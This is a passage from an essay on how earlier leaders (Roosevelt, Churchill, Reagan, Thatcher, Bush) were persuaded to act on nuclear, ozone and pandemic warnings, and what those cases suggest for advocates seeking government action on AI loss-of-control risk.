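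Judging their sincerity will be hard. The same commenter said that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, had proposed a ban on new data centres but dismissed AI as a bubble. Vice President Vance takes the technology seriously but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. If those descriptions are right, a candidate's position on data centres is a poor guide to what they would do about loss of control. Advocates could learn more by asking each candidate which AI systems they would stop a company from building, and what evidence they would need.

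## How were earlier leaders persuaded about nuclear war, the ozone layer and pandemics?

Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill, Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and George W. Bush all heard warnings that a technology or a disease could kill people on an enormous scale. The documents usually show that several people and motives played a part in changing a leader's mind, although popular accounts tend to credit a single letter, film or book.

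### Roosevelt and the Einstein letter

By early 1939, physicists knew that splitting uranium atoms might release enough energy for a bomb. That March, George Pegram of Columbia University approached the US Navy first. The Navy expressed interest and asked for updates, but nothing more came of it, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, first wanted to warn Belgium against selling Congolese uranium to Germany. He approached Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) credits Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, with the idea of also writing to the president. Sachs offered to deliver the letter to Roosevelt because "no scientist could sell it to him".

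The outbreak of war delayed the meeting until 11 October. Sachs presented the case aloud because he thought a busy president would barely take in another document. He began with nuclear power and medicine, then moved on to bombs. Roosevelt said Sachs's aim was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but convinced after a second meeting over breakfast the next day.

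Sachs had several advantages. He was a friend of Roosevelt's, war had begun less than six weeks earlier, nobody was lobbying against him, and he asked for very little. Eight days after the first meeting, Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000.

In early 1941 the committee had still not convinced the government's science administrators that a bomb was worth building, as Wellerstein (2014) explains in *A bomb without Einstein?*. The push came from Britain, where scientists estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it could be ready in about two years. According to the Nuclear Museum, the American committee's chairman locked the British reports in his safe without showing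 them to the other members, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible.

Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter, while the Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital. Wellerstein's view better fits the slow progress of the two years that followed. He also explains how the legend spread. After the war, the American government slipped the letter into many early copies of its official report on the bomb. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his support made the decision to build the bomb easier to defend.

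The letter put a group of experts inside the government, much as Sunak later did with his AI taskforce. But the government needed a specific estimate of what a bomb would require before it expanded their work into a large programme. Sachs was also asking Roosevelt to join a race, which is easier to ask of a leader at war than restraint. The danger was smaller than it looked, because Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known.

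### Churchill and Bohr

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, escaped to Britain in 1943, learned how far the bomb project had got, and expected an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. He urged the Americans and British to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready and work towards international control. He thought this would require countries to be far more open with one another.

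Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, found in the British archives that officials had managed Bohr's campaign from the start, though he is usually portrayed as an unworldly scientist who took on the politicians alone. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, had raised the problem with Bohr, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, helped him clarify his ideas. On 21 March 1944, Anderson himself told Churchill that the world faced either international control or an arms race, and asked to brief the War Cabinet and the heads of the armed forces. Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" He turned Anderson down again in April.

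Anderson and his allies hoped a famous scientist would do better, and arranged for Bohr to see Churchill on 16 May. One of them, worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper", planned to make him write a short summary beforehand. The meeting went very badly, with Churchill repeatedly interrupting Bohr to talk to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things. When Bohr asked whether he could send a letter, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive one, but not about politics.

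Accounts of Cherwell's role differ. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Cherwell did nothing to prepare Churchill and ended up bickering with him. Hymans thinks Cherwell attended the meeting to show that he supported Bohr. Both could be true, but Oppenheimer was not at the meeting, and Hymans worked from the officials' own letters.

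Bohr saw Roosevelt on 26 August and came away encouraged. About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to agree on its "control and use". Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* shows that they also ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin and, as Oppenheimer pointed out, had never proposed telling the world first.

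The argument reached Churchill through a senior minister, an ambassador, his own science adviser and one of the world's most eminent physicists, and he still refused. Some historians think he understood the bomb very well and wanted it as a threat against the Soviet Union, but Hymans argues that he barely understood it. In 1941 Churchill had written that he was "quite content with the existing explosives", and he seems to have thought of the bomb as a bigger version of them until 22 July 1945, when he read the full report of the first test. Hymans thinks Churchill cared most about binding Britain permanently to the United States, and that a secret project shared only by the two countries was a good way to do it.

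Both explanations are discouraging for advocates. If Churchill understood the bomb in 1944, understanding it did not make him want controls. If not, he learned from the test what sixteen months of advice had failed to teach him, but he then treated the bomb as a bargaining advantage over Stalin. Nobody knows whether Bohr's plan would have worked, since Stalin might have refused too.

### Reagan and nuclear weapons

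Reagan began his presidency in 1981 by expanding America's nuclear forces. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

*The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, is popularly credited with persuading Reagan, but it probably made an existing worry more vivid, as *Mission: Impossible* probably did for Biden. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, *Diary Entry*, 1983). He also wrote that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Gizmodo argues that he took the film as confirmation of that policy.

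Another explanation is Able Archer, a NATO exercise that November in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some in Moscow may have feared it was cover for a real attack. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia that month, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Two days after returning, Reagan wrote about setting up a channel for direct contact "outside the bureaucracy".

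The timing fits, but McFarlane was speaking in 2009, 26 years later. History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* quotes a presidential advisory board's eventual conclusion that the exercise may have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". This is evidence that the danger was real, but it doesn't show that Reagan knew how serious it was at the time.

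Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before either the film or the exercise. In November 1981 he proposed that the two countries give up their intermediate-range missiles, which is roughly what the treaty did six years later. In March 1983 he announced a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His goal, according to minutes from December 1984 quoted in War on the Rocks, was "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". His adviser Paul Nitze doubted that abolition was possible but turned the goal into a three-phase plan. Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, also wanted cuts.

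The effect of public pressure is hard to isolate. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives backed a freeze resolution the next year. Reagan opposed a freeze and then won 49 states in 1984. The movement may have made arms talks more attractive to him and to Congress, but he never accepted its main demand. The treaty he signed in 1987 was closer to his own 1981 proposal than to a freeze.

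Some conservatives who had trusted Reagan as an enemy of the Soviet Union opposed the treaty. He could answer them more credibly than a president with a reputation for being soft on the Soviets, as Nixon could on China. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew under Trump, accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Reagan, Thatcher and the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, turned out to be the main cause. Waxman (2019) notes that environmental policy had not been a priority for Reagan.

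Reagan's administration was split over an international treaty to limit CFCs. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could rely on hats and sunglasses instead. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits White House economists with helping to tip the debate. In a Council of Economic Advisers memo, *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) insisted that officials discussing the treaty should see its costs and benefits.

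The memo, which the National Security Archive has released, cited Environmental Protection Agency estimates of skin cancer deaths in the United States among people then alive or born by 2075. A freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 of these deaths, and a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The modest first step therefore accounted for about 93% of the lives saved. In talking points that June, the Council of Economic Advisers (1987) called the costs of control "relatively small" and cited a responsibility to future generations. By Calvert's reasoning, this advice should have carried extra weight, because economists in a deregulating White House were not expected to recommend regulation.

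Scholars dispute how much the cost-benefit figures influenced Reagan. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses costs and benefits to explain why the United States adopted the ozone treaty and rejected a later one on climate change. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw objects that the two problems differ in other important ways and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. According to the Independent Institute, Reiner Grundmann, a scholar of science policy, has also challenged the idea that Reagan was persuaded by the numbers. The R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could* mentions more personal explanations, such as Reagan's own skin cancer and his love of the outdoors. At the least, the cost-benefit analysis gave the treaty's supporters an answer to colleagues who said the treaty would cost too much.

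Industry made the decision easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had supported international limits since 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* recounts that Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later attributed part of the Montreal Protocol's success to cheaper and more efficient alternatives. Governments adopted the treaty in September 1987, the US Senate approved it the following March, and every country eventually ratified it.

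Thatcher came to the subject through a diplomat, Crispin Tickell. *Thatcher first to tackle climate change* (Darwall, 2013) reports that on a flight from Paris in May 1984, she asked her officials for new ideas for a summit, and Tickell suggested climate change. He later drafted much of her speech to the Royal Society on 27 September 1988. In it she warned that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself" and discussed greenhouse gases as well as ozone.

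The issue suited Thatcher, who had been a research chemist. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* describes her as consciously looking for subjects that voters would care about once economic problems eased. She also presented it as a conservative cause, telling her party that Conservatives were the earth's "guardians and trustees for generations to come" (Liberal England, 2025). Her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, preferred to think she wanted an excuse for closing coal mines, according to DeSmog's *How Margaret Thatcher Came to Sound the Climate Alarm* (2014). The environmentalist Jonathon Porritt remembered that people who had dismissed green issues as a concern of "tree-hugging weirdos" decided the issues must be serious if she was raising them.

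In March 1989, 123 countries attended Margaret Thatcher's London conference on ozone. While editing a speech for her that month, Tickell (1989) suggested she say that if governments could not cope with the "relatively narrow problem" of ozone, they had almost no chance of coping with climate change. They did cope with ozone, but this prepared them poorly for climate change, which required replacing most of the world's energy supply rather than a few chemicals.

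Thatcher's own interest did not last. The Margaret Thatcher Centre's *Margaret Thatcher's 'Green Phase'* (2025) dates it to 1988–1990. By 2002, climate politics had become much more partisan, and she complained in her book *Statecraft* that campaigners used global warming as an excuse for worldwide socialism. But the Hadley Centre, a climate research institute she opened in 1990, still exists, and Sunak's institute also outlasted his government.

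### Bush and the 1918 influenza

In August 2005, George W. Bush took John Barry's *The Great Influenza* on holiday to his Texas ranch. The book is a history of the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 50 million people. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, back in Washington he gave the book to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her the country needed a national strategy. On 1 November he announced one and asked for $7.1 billion, mainly for vaccines and anti-flu drugs.

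The book was probably not the only influence on Bush's pandemic policy, although the Los Angeles Times (2005) wrote that October, "When Bush reads a book, it can change the world." The health department had published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, a year before his holiday, according to a timeline by Trust for America's Health. A strain of bird flu had killed about 60 people by the time of his announcement. In his speech that day, Bush called the SARS outbreak, which had spread from China to several countries, a preview of what influenza could do (the White House, 2005). Rashmee, in *From George W. Bush's propensity to read books came the US policy*, adds that he had worried about bioterrorism since the attacks of 2001. Hurricane Katrina also struck in August 2005, and the government's slow response drew fierce criticism.

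Barry's book therefore probably didn't give Bush the idea of a pandemic plan, but it may well have made the plan a higher priority for him. Much of the story comes from Townsend, who told it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it reflected well on Bush. Business Insider reported that she remembered him saying a pandemic might "not happen on our watch", but that the nation needed a plan.

Bush also had little to lose. No industry would suffer, drug companies would receive large orders, and the sum was well under 1% of federal spending. Some critics' only complaint was that he had been slow.

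The White House published progress reports on the plan into 2007, and parts of it lasted much longer. In December 2006, Bush signed a law creating BARDA, an agency with its own staff that pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments. Fourteen years later, it helped to fund COVID-19 vaccines. The national stockpile, by contrast, depended on repeated purchases. Officials used many of its masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them, so supplies had run down by the time COVID-19 arrived. Business Insider concluded that in 2020 Trump ignored or contradicted almost all of Bush's suggestions.

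### Comparing the cases

| Leader | Who made the case | Threat | Fit with the leader's politics | Opposition | Cost of acting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1939 | A friend, for refugee physicists | A German bomb | Good | Almost none | $6,000 at first | A committee; a full bomb project after two more years |
| Churchill, 1944 | Ministers, advisers and Bohr | A post-war arms race | Poor | Churchill himself | Sharing control with Stalin | Refusal |
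| Reagan, 1983–87 | His own staff, protesters, then Gorbachev | Nuclear war | Good on the goal, mixed on the method | Some conservatives | A class of missiles | A treaty that lasted until 2019 |
| Reagan, 1987 | Economists and environmental officials | Skin cancer | Mixed | More conservative advisers | Relatively small | The Montreal Protocol, still in force |
| Thatcher, 1988 | A diplomat | Ozone loss and climate change | Good at first | Some free-marketeers | Small for ozone, large for climate | Lasting action on ozone; she turned against climate campaigners |
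| Bush, 2005 | Aides and a book | Pandemic flu | Good | Very little | $7.1 billion requested | A plan that partly survived |

Someone with good access to the leader spoke up in every case, including Churchill's, so access cannot explain why he refused and the others acted. The clearest differences are that Bohr's plan required giving up an exclusive weapon and conflicted with what Churchill wanted most. Trump's decisions in 2026 show a similar pattern. He accepted a voluntary order and an unenforceable accord, but not the standards body that powerful company heads opposed.

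Most of the threats that led to action were easy to picture, such as a Nazi atomic bomb, skin cancer or a repeat of the 1918 flu, unlike an arms race several years away. Mass protest preceded only one of the decisions, Reagan's treaty, so these cases offer little support for relying on public pressure. They don't show that it fails either, because most of the measures required so little sacrifice that leaders could adopt them without being pushed.

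### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Six decisions by five leaders are a small, unrepresentative sample. Suppose advisers bring leaders 100 serious warnings and leaders act on 10. If historians write about 8 of the 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, 8 of the 13 recorded cases (62%) will be successes, even though the true success rate is 10%.

The records add to this problem, because a failed warning may leave only a note in a margin, while a successful one leaves a treaty or an agency whose staff have reason to celebrate its origins. Anderson's memos to Churchill were secret, and Bohr's campaign might be as obscure as most failures if he had been less famous.

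The sample also leaves out leaders who acted on warnings that proved wrong. In 1976 President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate every American against swine flu after a cluster of cases at an army base. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme amid suspicion that the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder. The pandemic never came. A politician who remembers 1976 could reasonably object when an adviser cites Bush's foresight.

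### How AI differs

In 1944 the American and British governments owned the bomb project, so Roosevelt and Churchill could have decided to slow it down or share it. But private companies build the most powerful AI systems, so a president who wants to restrain these companies has to use laws, contracts or persuasion, and company leaders can lobby him against it.

Those companies also expect far larger profits than the makers of CFCs did. DuPont could sell its CFC customers something else, but AI developers have no obvious substitute that would earn as much as more capable AI, and investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars expecting it to arrive. In this respect AI looks more like fossil fuels, where governments have found it much harder to act.

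The evidence about AI risk is also more disputed. By 1987 scientists had measured the ozone hole, and nobody doubted that nuclear bombs worked or that influenza had killed millions. No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and experts disagree about whether one could. Today's advocates are closest to Sachs, who got a committee, and Bohr, who got nothing, because both had to argue from theory before anyone had tested a bomb.

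The American bomb project accelerated when British scientists estimated what a weapon would require and how soon it could be ready. Advocates of action on AI risk might therefore be more persuasive with a similarly specific forecast, from a body like the AI Security Institute, of when particular systems could evade their operators' control. But a leader convinced by such a forecast may want the technology for their own side, as Churchill did after the first bomb test.
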